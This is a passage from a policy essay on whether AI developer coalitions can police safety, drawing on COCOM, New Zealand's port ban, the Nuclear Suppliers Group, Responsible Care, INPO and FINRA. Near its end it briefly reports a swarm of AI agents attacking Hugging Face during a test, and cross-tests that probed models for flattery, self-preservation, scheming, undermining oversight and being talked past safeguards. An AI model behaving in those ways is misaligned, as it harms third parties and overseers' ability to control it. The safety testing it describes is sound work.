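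Members' representatives met every week in Paris to consider these requests. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures show what happened to them:

| Year | Requests | Of which American | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 |

The rest were withdrawn or still pending. The United States made about two fifths of the requests, but by this count none of the 101 refused were American. In 1977, the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that COCOM refused. Europeans complained of hypocrisy. A more innocent explanation is that American companies first had to satisfy their own government's stricter controls, so the weakest requests presumably never reached COCOM. American companies were also often the only suppliers of computers, which needed exceptions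 more than almost any other product.

The suspicion did harm whether or not it was fair. The United States regularly missed the committee's deadlines for answering other members' requests, and some foreign businessmen believed it was delaying their sales to help American competitors. French officials thought members in general blocked a rival's product until they could sell a similar one. An AI coalition whose members can delay each other's releases on safety grounds would invite the same accusation. It would be hard to disprove, because a member with a commercial motive could give the same reasons as one with a genuine safety concern.

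### The Toshiba-Kongsberg breach

COCOM had no inspectors. Each government licensed its own exporters, and the other members relied on it to check what those exporters told it.

In April 1981, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. The machines could cut very smooth ship propellers, which make submarines quieter and harder to track. COCOM's rules banned the sale of machine tools that cut along three or more axes, and these had nine. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines were a simpler, two-axis model for civilian use. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its government that the controls were for the simpler model. In a second deal,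 worth $10.7 million, Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the company called them "drilling machines", and the ministry let them through without question.

The breach took years to come out, and King's College London gives two accounts of how it did. In one, an employee of a small trading company involved in the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to COCOM. In the other, the American military noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked back from that to the breach. Both accounts may be true, and in neither did COCOM's own procedures uncover the breach.

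Presenting evidence didn't bring a quick admission either. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's recollections of the affair, the United States first confronted Japan with intelligence about the sales in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. In December the United States presented better evidence, which Japan rejected using information that Toshiba had supplied. The United States then raised the case at a COCOM meeting in January 1987. Norway soon began a serious investigation, but Japan admitted the violation only between May and July, after the story had reached the American press and about six years after the first contract. In the formal models, a lag of even three rounds made compliance fragile.

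National governments, not COCOM, imposed the penalties. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more in sales. It also banned C. Itoh, the trading house that had brokered the deal, from exporting machine tools to those countries for three months. Executives of Toshiba Machine and its parent company resigned, and the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports criminal convictions. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Japan and Norway both tightened their export controls.

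The US Congress wanted further sanctions. The administration opposed them, arguing in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987) that the problem was broader than the two companies. Congress passed them anyway in August 1988, and from that December the United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. The CIA analyst recalls that both sides leaked intelligence that helped their case. Some members of Congress were already angry about the trade deficit with Japan, so it is hard to tell how much of the punishment was for the breach.

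The administration had some grounds for saying the problem was widespread. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Of the governments involved, only West Germany's had cooperated with the investigation, and Norway's own trade ministry had destroyed important documents.

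Breaches also encouraged other breaches. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Refusing again would have lost Toshiba the order without keeping such machines out of Soviet hands. France had justified its own sale partly by saying that COCOM "did not work very well".

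The penalty for getting caught may also have looked tolerable beforehand. Toshiba Machine's two deals brought in about $28 million. If it had expected a ban to cost it $100 million in sales, breaking the rules would still have looked profitable if it put the chance of being caught below about 28 per cent. This estimate leaves out the resignations, the American sanctions and the damage to its parent company's reputation, but it also assumes that discovery would certainly bring the penalty. A company that knew what the French were getting away with might have put the chance much lower.

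### Whether the controls worked

Unlike a safety coalition, COCOM wanted its main outsider to stay weak. It's unclear how far it succeeded. Lind and Mastanduno cite an estimate that restrictions on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but it came from Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls and so was not a neutral judge. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy's difficulty in using the foreign technology it obtained. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from AFSA, the association of American diplomats, gives an example of this difficulty. A 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers.

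According to the same article, the best indirect evidence for the controls is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. But the lobbying shows only that Soviet leaders wanted the goods, and they may have overestimated how useful the goods would be.

Officials in West Germany, France and Japan expected that things would be only slightly different without COCOM. Their governments would have banned arms exports anyway. By Downs and colleagues' measure, that part of the agreement was shallow, since it required little that members would not have done alone. The deeper part covered dual-use technology, where members argued, asked for exceptions and sometimes cheated.

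Outsiders also adapted. In 1962, the United States tried to delay a Soviet oil pipeline by stopping its allies from selling the steel pipe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in COCOM. West Germany forced its companies to cancel contracts they had already signed, but Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also sold pipe. The pipeline was about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland, which were outsiders but not targets, could supply some of the goods that COCOM banned. They cooperated with COCOM informally and somewhat unpredictably, mostly to avoid a serious quarrel with its members.

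COCOM ended soon after the Soviet Union did. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and is not aimed at any named country. Its members share a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself whether to sell them.

### New Zealand's refusal

New Zealand broke openly with its alliance. The United States, Australia and New Zealand had signed the ANZUS security treaty in 1951, which commits them to consult one another, maintain their capacity to resist attack and respond to an attack on any of them. The treaty has no provision on warships visiting ports, but the American government considered accepting such visits an obligation of the alliance. It would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons.

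David Lange's Labour government, which took office in 1984, banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from New Zealand's ports. The United States then asked to send the USS *Buchanan*, a conventionally powered destroyer capable of carrying nuclear depth charges. New Zealand could not verify whether the ship was carrying any, and refused the visit in February 1985. The United States, as the alliance's leader, needed no monitoring to discover the breach, because New Zealand announced it.

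Within days, the United States began cutting military and intelligence ties with New Zealand. New Zealand lost joint exercises and much of its training with American forces, as well as a large part of the intelligence it had received. In August 1986, the United States suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand.

Much of the relationship continued, though. The United States imposed no trade sanctions, and American flights to Antarctica still left from Christchurch. New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes network, through which five English-speaking countries share intercepted communications. Australia kept training with both allies, but separately. The United States mostly withdrew benefits it didn't need to provide and kept the arrangements that were useful to it.

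The punishment failed if its aim was to change New Zealand's policy. Parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987, the main opposition party accepted it before winning the 1990 election, and no government has repealed it since. The United States made most of the later policy changes. It took nuclear weapons off its surface ships after the Cold War and resumed much of the military cooperation in the 2010s. In 2016 an American destroyer visited New Zealand with the ban still in force.

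New Zealand probably held out because it was far from any likely enemy and had little need for the protection it lost. Some officials may even have welcomed the loss. In a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2004, former senior officials were reported as saying that the policy had appealed partly because it might take New Zealand out of the alliance and so reduce the pressure to spend on defence. The United States could have done much more damage through trade, but it chose not to.

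The punishment may still have deterred other countries. American officials worried about anti-nuclear movements in Australia, Denmark and Japan, but none of those governments later turned American warships away as New Zealand had. The South Pacific nuclear-free-zone treaty, which New Zealand and its neighbours began signing in August 1985, let each country decide for itself about visiting ships. New Zealand's treatment may have encouraged this caution, although Australia had wanted to protect its alliance with the United States all along.

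Students who were expelled in the laboratory games lost most of their income. New Zealand lost only one kind of access and kept its markets. An AI developer that left a testing coalition would be closer to New Zealand's position, because it would still have its models and customers. Unless the coalition withheld benefits that mattered to its business, the developer would probably adjust as New Zealand did.

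### The nuclear exporters and India

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for sales. The group also included France, a major seller that had not signed the treaty either.

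The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. It decides by consensus, its guidelines are not legally binding, and it has no penalties or inspectors of its own. Its most important condition, adopted in 1992, was that members would sell reactors and fuel to a state outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if that state opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors.

Members also tell one another when they refuse to sell sensitive equipment, and any other member is expected to consult the one that refused before approving essentially the same sale. Diplomats call this the no-undercut practice, and it addresses the problem that helped bring Toshiba into the Soviet deal. A seller is more willing to refuse an order if its rivals are unlikely to take it, and the buyer can't just go from one supplier to the next. The practice can work without punishment, but only if members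 are honest about what they are selling. AI developers could do something similar by warning one another about customers they had turned away for seeking help with weapons.

Then the club made an exception for India, the country that had prompted its creation. The United States wanted closer relations with India and a share of its reactor market. Under a plan announced in 2005, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection. Because the military facilities would stay closed, India could not meet the group's 1992 condition, and the United States asked the other members to waive it.

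Several small members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested another weapon. Any of them could have blocked the exemption, but a veto is little use to a member that can't risk opposing the club's leader alone. After heavy American lobbying and an Indian statement repeating its voluntary pledge not to test, they all gave way in September 2008 and accepted an exemption with no automatic cut-off.

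Supporters could reasonably claim that the deal brought a large outsider partly under the rules. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. It has not tested a weapon since the exemption, but its last test was in 1998, ten years earlier. Critics pointed out that imported fuel for civilian reactors would leave India more of its own uranium for bombs. India's stockpile has since reached an estimated 190 warheads, although nobody knows how large it would have been without the exemption.

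India's exemption had a mixed effect on the club's standards. States that had given up nuclear weapons to gain access to civilian technology saw India get similar access while keeping its weapons. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and has not signed the treaty, asked for the same treatment and didn't get it. China then agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an agreement from before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. Other members disputed this claim but could not stop the project. China might have gone ahead without India's exemption, but the exemption made its conduct harder to criticise.

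In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its conditions for selling the most sensitive technology, the kind used to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and required buyers to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When India applied for full membership in 2016, China led the opposition and called for the same criteria to apply to all states outside the treaty.

India had waited 34 years for the exemption, and it got better terms than Pakistan largely because it was a bigger market and a more useful partner. A closed AI coalition would have similar reasons to favour a powerful outsider. Admitting that outsider on easier terms might allow the coalition to test some models that would otherwise go untested, but smaller developers that had accepted the full rules would have reason to ask for the same terms.

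### How far these cases carry over to AI

None of the three clubs could punish offenders effectively on its own. Whoever controlled something the offender wanted, usually the United States, did the punishing and decided which offences mattered. Japan and Norway had accepted the rule that their companies secretly broke, and they gave in to pressure and reformed. New Zealand and India openly rejected the rule and largely got their way. Perhaps reduced access works better against hidden breaches than against open dissent. But Japan also depended heavily on American customers and protection, which could explain its behaviour just as well.

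Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, particularly when all three had the same leader. They are also well known because something went wrong in them. If COCOM deterred a company from asking to sell a machine, there is probably no record of it, and historians have written little about clubs that collapsed in their first year. The bias can also work the other way, since cheats whom COCOM never caught left no record either. The cases are good evidence that particular things can happen, such as a leader exempting a favoured outsider, but not of how often they happen.

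These clubs also dealt with things that are easier to watch than AI. Nuclear reactors are large and cannot move, and a warship in harbour is easy to see. Toshiba's nine-axis machines stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes each and had to pass through customs, yet they still reached Leningrad on false paperwork. From the late 1970s, the United States wanted COCOM to control the know-how for making advanced products as well as the products. Other members objected that their governments had no legal power over know-how and that nobody could clearly separate it from the equipment.

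An AI coalition would have this difficulty from the start. A developer can send software abroad without shipping anything through customs, and can keep unfavourable test results on its own computers. Advanced chips are more like the goods that COCOM and the nuclear exporters tried to control, but counting chips doesn't show whether anyone tested the models that run on them. To find that out, the other members would need access to the developer's records and staff, which none of these three clubs required its members to give.

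## What industry self-regulation shows about safety

Some American industries have opened their members to inspection more than those state clubs did. Nuclear utilities let engineers from other utilities examine their plants, and stockbrokers have to show their books to a body they fund and the government supervises. Chemical makers promised one another cleaner and safer plants, but for years they took each company's word for it. The chemical industry has the best statistics of the three, because thousands of its plants have to report their pollution to the government every year, whether or not their owners made the promise.

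### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of the American public that viewed chemical companies favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent by 1990. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours that every member had to adopt. According to Nash, who has studied such codes, trade associations impose them only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

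*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code required a continuing reduction in waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

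To find out what the codes achieved, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They scored each plant by comparing its weighted emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and industry, then combined the plants' scores into a score for each firm.

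Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm's progress before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left in those years, so this test could easily have missed a real effect, but neither test showed members improving faster.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, however, non-members began cutting their emissions faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. An AI coalition could have a similar effect if regulators and journalists took membership as a reason to focus on non-members instead.

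### Why poor performers join

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join, and those that joined may already have differed from those that didn't. Researchers call this a selection effect. For example, hospital patients are sicker than other people, but that doesn't show that hospitals make people ill.

Suppose clean firms would cut their pollution by 5 per cent a year, and dirty firms by 2 per cent, with or without a programme. If mostly dirty firms join, members will lag behind other firms even though the programme has done no harm. If the firms that join were already planning to clean up, the programme will seem to have caused cuts they would have made anyway.

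King and Lenox found that firms whose plants were dirtier than their competitors' were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large firms and firms with well-known names. A company with a poor record had good reason to join, because outsiders had trouble telling good members from bad ones, and after an accident it could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes and concluded that poor performers may join to shield themselves, but a credible threat of expulsion can keep them away.

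This is a problem for the seal of approval, which looked like the safest benefit for an AI coalition to reserve for its members. A developer with weak testing would gain the most from a seal it could get without improving.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove the selection effect by finding reasons for a company to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join Responsible Care, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the emissions of plants like the one in Louisiana still differ from those of similar plants outside the programme, the programme is a more likely cause. The method fails if Dow develops cleaner technology for New Jersey and also installs it in Louisiana.

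They also doubt the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plants' sizes in earlier years. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the ratio of that year's output to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80.

An early version of their study, covering 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, estimated the effect of membership on pollution per employee at between a 2 per cent reduction and a 12 per cent increase. The version published in a journal in 2013 covered more plants and estimated an increase of about 15 per cent. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it remains unclear whether membership made companies dirtier, but neither version supports the claim that it made them cleaner.

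### Accidents, inspectors and reputation

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. A different method, which compares members' plants with outsiders' plants that looked about as likely to belong, gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100, or roughly 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same. Even the lower figure would save an estimated $180 million a year.

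The programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution because members used one another's advice on preventing explosions and ignored the advice on emissions. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on this research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, describes a reportable accident as one that kills at least one person or puts three in hospital. A company can hardly hide an accident of that size, and it loses its own workers and equipment, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm its neighbours. Neither study tests this explanation. By analogy, AI developers would probably act faster on shared advice about protecting their models from theft than on advice about harms that fall on other people.

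Critics of Responsible Care wanted outside inspectors, and the industry eventually agreed. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the study's findings, an industry representative replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, the industry association required every member to get outside certification. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, recalls that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme fulfil its promise.

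Later studies are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study might have missed a modest improvement.

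One possible reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without learning whether the system reduces pollution. An auditor could likewise confirm that an AI developer has a testing procedure without running any tests.

Responsible Care seems to have helped the companies themselves. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. The harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once Responsible Care existed. Perhaps investors had noticed that members were having fewer accidents, or perhaps a public promise was enough to reassure them. Either way, the industry's reputation recovered during years when researchers found no sign that membership reduced pollution. Public trust in an AI coalition would therefore be weak evidence that its members' models had become safer.

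### Inspection by other nuclear utilities

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman recalled that the utilities had realised an accident at any plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea.

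Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant watching people work, and then grades the plant. INPO never makes the grades public, but once a year it gathers the utilities' chief executives and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant did badly has to face peers who understand what the grade means and whose own businesses the plant endangers.

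A low grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer takes INPO's findings into account. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a similar specialised insurer for AI, ideally owned jointly by the few major developers it would cover against catastrophes. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, is less confident in insurance. He points out that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial airliner, and that insurance did not prevent Three Mile Island.

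Secrecy helps the inspectors, since operators are more likely to admit mistakes to somebody who won't publish them. But it also keeps people living near a badly run plant from learning its grade. A campaign group sued for INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them confidential, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material.

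### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's influence came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its managers to change much. In March 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down.

The company drew up a recovery plan, but in January 1988 INPO sent it a scathing letter saying the plan avoided the main problem, senior management. Within months, both the president and the chairman had left. The reactors began to restart in 1989, about two years after the shutdown.

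INPO's criticism had a visible effect only after the NRC had closed the plant. By then the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart, which a damning verdict from its peers could jeopardise. Without the NRC, the company could have ignored INPO's letter as it had ignored earlier criticism. INPO still contributed the judgement of fellow operators that senior management was the problem, which the NRC might have found hard to supply itself.

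Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO may have done this only twice in about twenty years because the threat of doing it was usually enough, or because it was reluctant to report its own members.

American reactors became more reliable. A typical reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year around 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no group of utilities stayed outside INPO for comparison. It is hard to isolate a programme's effect when nearly every company in an industry joins at the same time, which is partly why Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied the chemical industry instead.

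Peer inspection can also fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it.

### How brokers police one another

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulator for American stockbrokers. It took its present form in 2007, but its predecessors go back to the 1930s. Thomas, who wants a similar body for AI, explains that a brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and investigates complaints, and it can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it permanently.

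The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets, supervises FINRA. It can reject FINRA's rules, and it requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. A firm that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, so supervision doesn't have to slow every change.

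The government originally meant to interfere much less. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, writes that William Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation proved to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change rules and review punishments.

Courts may increase the supervision further. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, since expulsion could put the firm out of business. Frazier argues that the more power a private regulator has over companies, the more government review it needs, and the more it loses the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

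FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more and increased their profits. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to protect investors from its members but had not stopped the practice. The scandal led the SEC to demand more outsiders on the predecessor's board.

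Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a FINRA member while he ran an enormous investment fraud, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office afterwards. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite repeated warnings, so government oversight failed as well as self-regulation.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examines ordinary cases through records on individual advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of that group found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. The system evidently identifies many offenders but does not keep them out of the industry. Researchers could discover this because FINRA publishes the records, whereas INPO does not publish its grades.

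According to Thomas, the SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives and consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh its weaknesses. This is some evidence in favor of self-regulation, although the SEC was partly assessing its own supervision.

### What separates the weak case from the stronger ones

| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
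| Who joins | Companies that choose to belong to the trade association | Every nuclear utility | Every brokerage firm, by law |
| Who inspects | At first nobody from outside; later, certifiers | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | FINRA's own examiners |
| What stays confidential | Companies' assessments of themselves | Grades and inspection reports | Much of the examination work, but not brokers' disciplinary records |
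| Main sanctions | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Shame before peers, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| What happened | No sign of lower pollution; possibly fewer accidents | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, with no comparison group | Many offenders caught, many of them soon back at work; some large scandals missed |

INPO and FINRA had inspectors who looked at how members behaved, penalties that members feared and a government agency that could step in. In the 1990s, Responsible Care had none of these. It later added certifiers but no harsher penalties, and the studies found no improvement. Penalties and government backing therefore look more important than inspection alone, though more thorough inspection might have worked better.

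King and Lenox also suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to impose penalties, because trade associations face legal and practical difficulties in punishing their own members. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they had studied only one programme in detail.

Other differences could also explain the results. A shared disaster is unlikely to be one of them, because the chemical industry had Bhopal and still produced a weak programme. A disaster is probably a better explanation of why an industry sets up a self-regulatory body than of whether that body works.

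A lack of direct rivalry is a more plausible explanation. Until the 1990s, most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. Then many states opened their electricity markets, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not deteriorate at these reactors and improved by some measures.

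Nuclear plants can evidently stay safe under some competition. But a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has a commercial reason to prevent safety problems that could shut it down. An AI developer, by contrast, loses sales when it delays a model's release for more testing, at least in the short term.

Brokers compete fiercely yet submit to FINRA, which suggests that rivals can discipline one another if the law requires them all to take part. A government agency also backed both stronger bodies, and none of these cases includes a self-regulator that succeeded without such backing. The chemical industry also had a federal environmental regulator, but the regulator enforced its own rules, not the association's codes.

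Frontier developers are few, like nuclear utilities, and compete with each other, like brokers. Thomas estimates that an AI body might have a dozen members. Inspectors could get to know each of them well, and a fraud like Madoff's would be harder to hide. But expelling one of a dozen developers would be a political event, particularly if the government relied on its models, whereas FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms without attracting much attention.

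The two stronger bodies also had practically no outsiders. INPO took in every nuclear utility, and the law required every broker to join FINRA, so neither faced an outsider that could skip the tests and get to market first. Only Responsible Care's members competed with companies that had stayed out, as a closed coalition's members do, and it has the weakest record of the three.

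## What AI developers' coalitions have done so far

AI developers have formed several small, overlapping groups, none of which includes every frontier developer. By early December 2026, developers had formed a standing association, completed one exchange of safety tests, signed a page of promises at the White House and planned a standards body of their own.

| Arrangement | Members | What they share or promise | Who checks | Penalty | What the public knows about compliance |
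|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) and its information-sharing agreement (2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Flaws, threats and dangerous abilities | Nobody outside the group | None announced | Very little |
| Cross-tests (2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to released models | Each company tests the other | Loss of access | Both published their results |
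| Proposed cross-testing contract (2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to commercial models | Each company tests the other | Presumably a lawsuit for breach of contract | Nothing to comply with unless they sign |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | An auditor that each company hires | None | The earliest deadline is 31 December 2026 |
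| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Not set out | Nothing to comply with until it launches |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit association that publishes advice on testing and safeguards and helps pay for outside safety research. To join, a company must develop frontier models and show a commitment to making them safe. The Forum is therefore a closed coalition, although outsiders can read and use what it publishes.

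In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information that they would not want to publish. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, such as a way of wording requests that gets past a model's refusals; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

By Thurnherr's ranking, news of a dangerous ability would be among the most sensitive of these. The Forum announced no inspectors or penalties along with the agreement. A member that doesn't report a flaw will probably go undetected unless another member suffers the same attack and works out who already knew. The nuclear exporters' practice of warning each other about customers they have refused is easier to police, because a supplier that sells to one of those customers eventually has to deliver a reactor, which is hard to hide.

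It is hard to tell how much information the Forum's members share with one another. The *FLARE-AI* survey found few signs of such sharing, but a survey would find little trace of confidential reports. The members had plenty to share in 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs. He argues that every developer should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack. He doesn't discuss whether the Forum's members had warned one another about such behaviour or learned of it from the news. The Forum could clear up some of this by publishing the number of reports its members exchange each year, which would reveal nothing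 useful to attackers.

### Scores on the 2023 White House promises

In the month the Forum was founded, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The Forum's members scored highest as a group.

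Membership may have helped the six members, but there are simpler explanations. All six were among the first seven companies to sign, and the commitments mostly describe work that frontier developers do anyway. Several later signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are mainly software companies with less to report. The members can also afford staff to write safety reports. Selection probably makes the Forum look better, because its founders were already doing safety work, whereas it may have made Responsible Care look worse.

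A fairer test would compare each company's score before and after it joined, but four of the members founded the Forum within days of making the commitments, so they have no score from before they joined. That leaves only two cases, Amazon and Meta.

The scores also measure what companies disclose more than what they do. On protecting model weights, the average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing how, partly to avoid helping thieves. The low scores show that the public can't check whether companies kept this promise, which is itself a problem, but they don't show that 11 companies broke it.

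### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in August. This exchange was close to the hypothetical deal between A and B, except that the models were already on the market.

Each company let the other use its models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, with some of the usual external safeguards disabled. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine human oversight. Of these OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their developer's instructions over a user's, how easily a user could persuade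 them to ignore their safeguards, how often they made things up and whether they schemed against the people they worked for.

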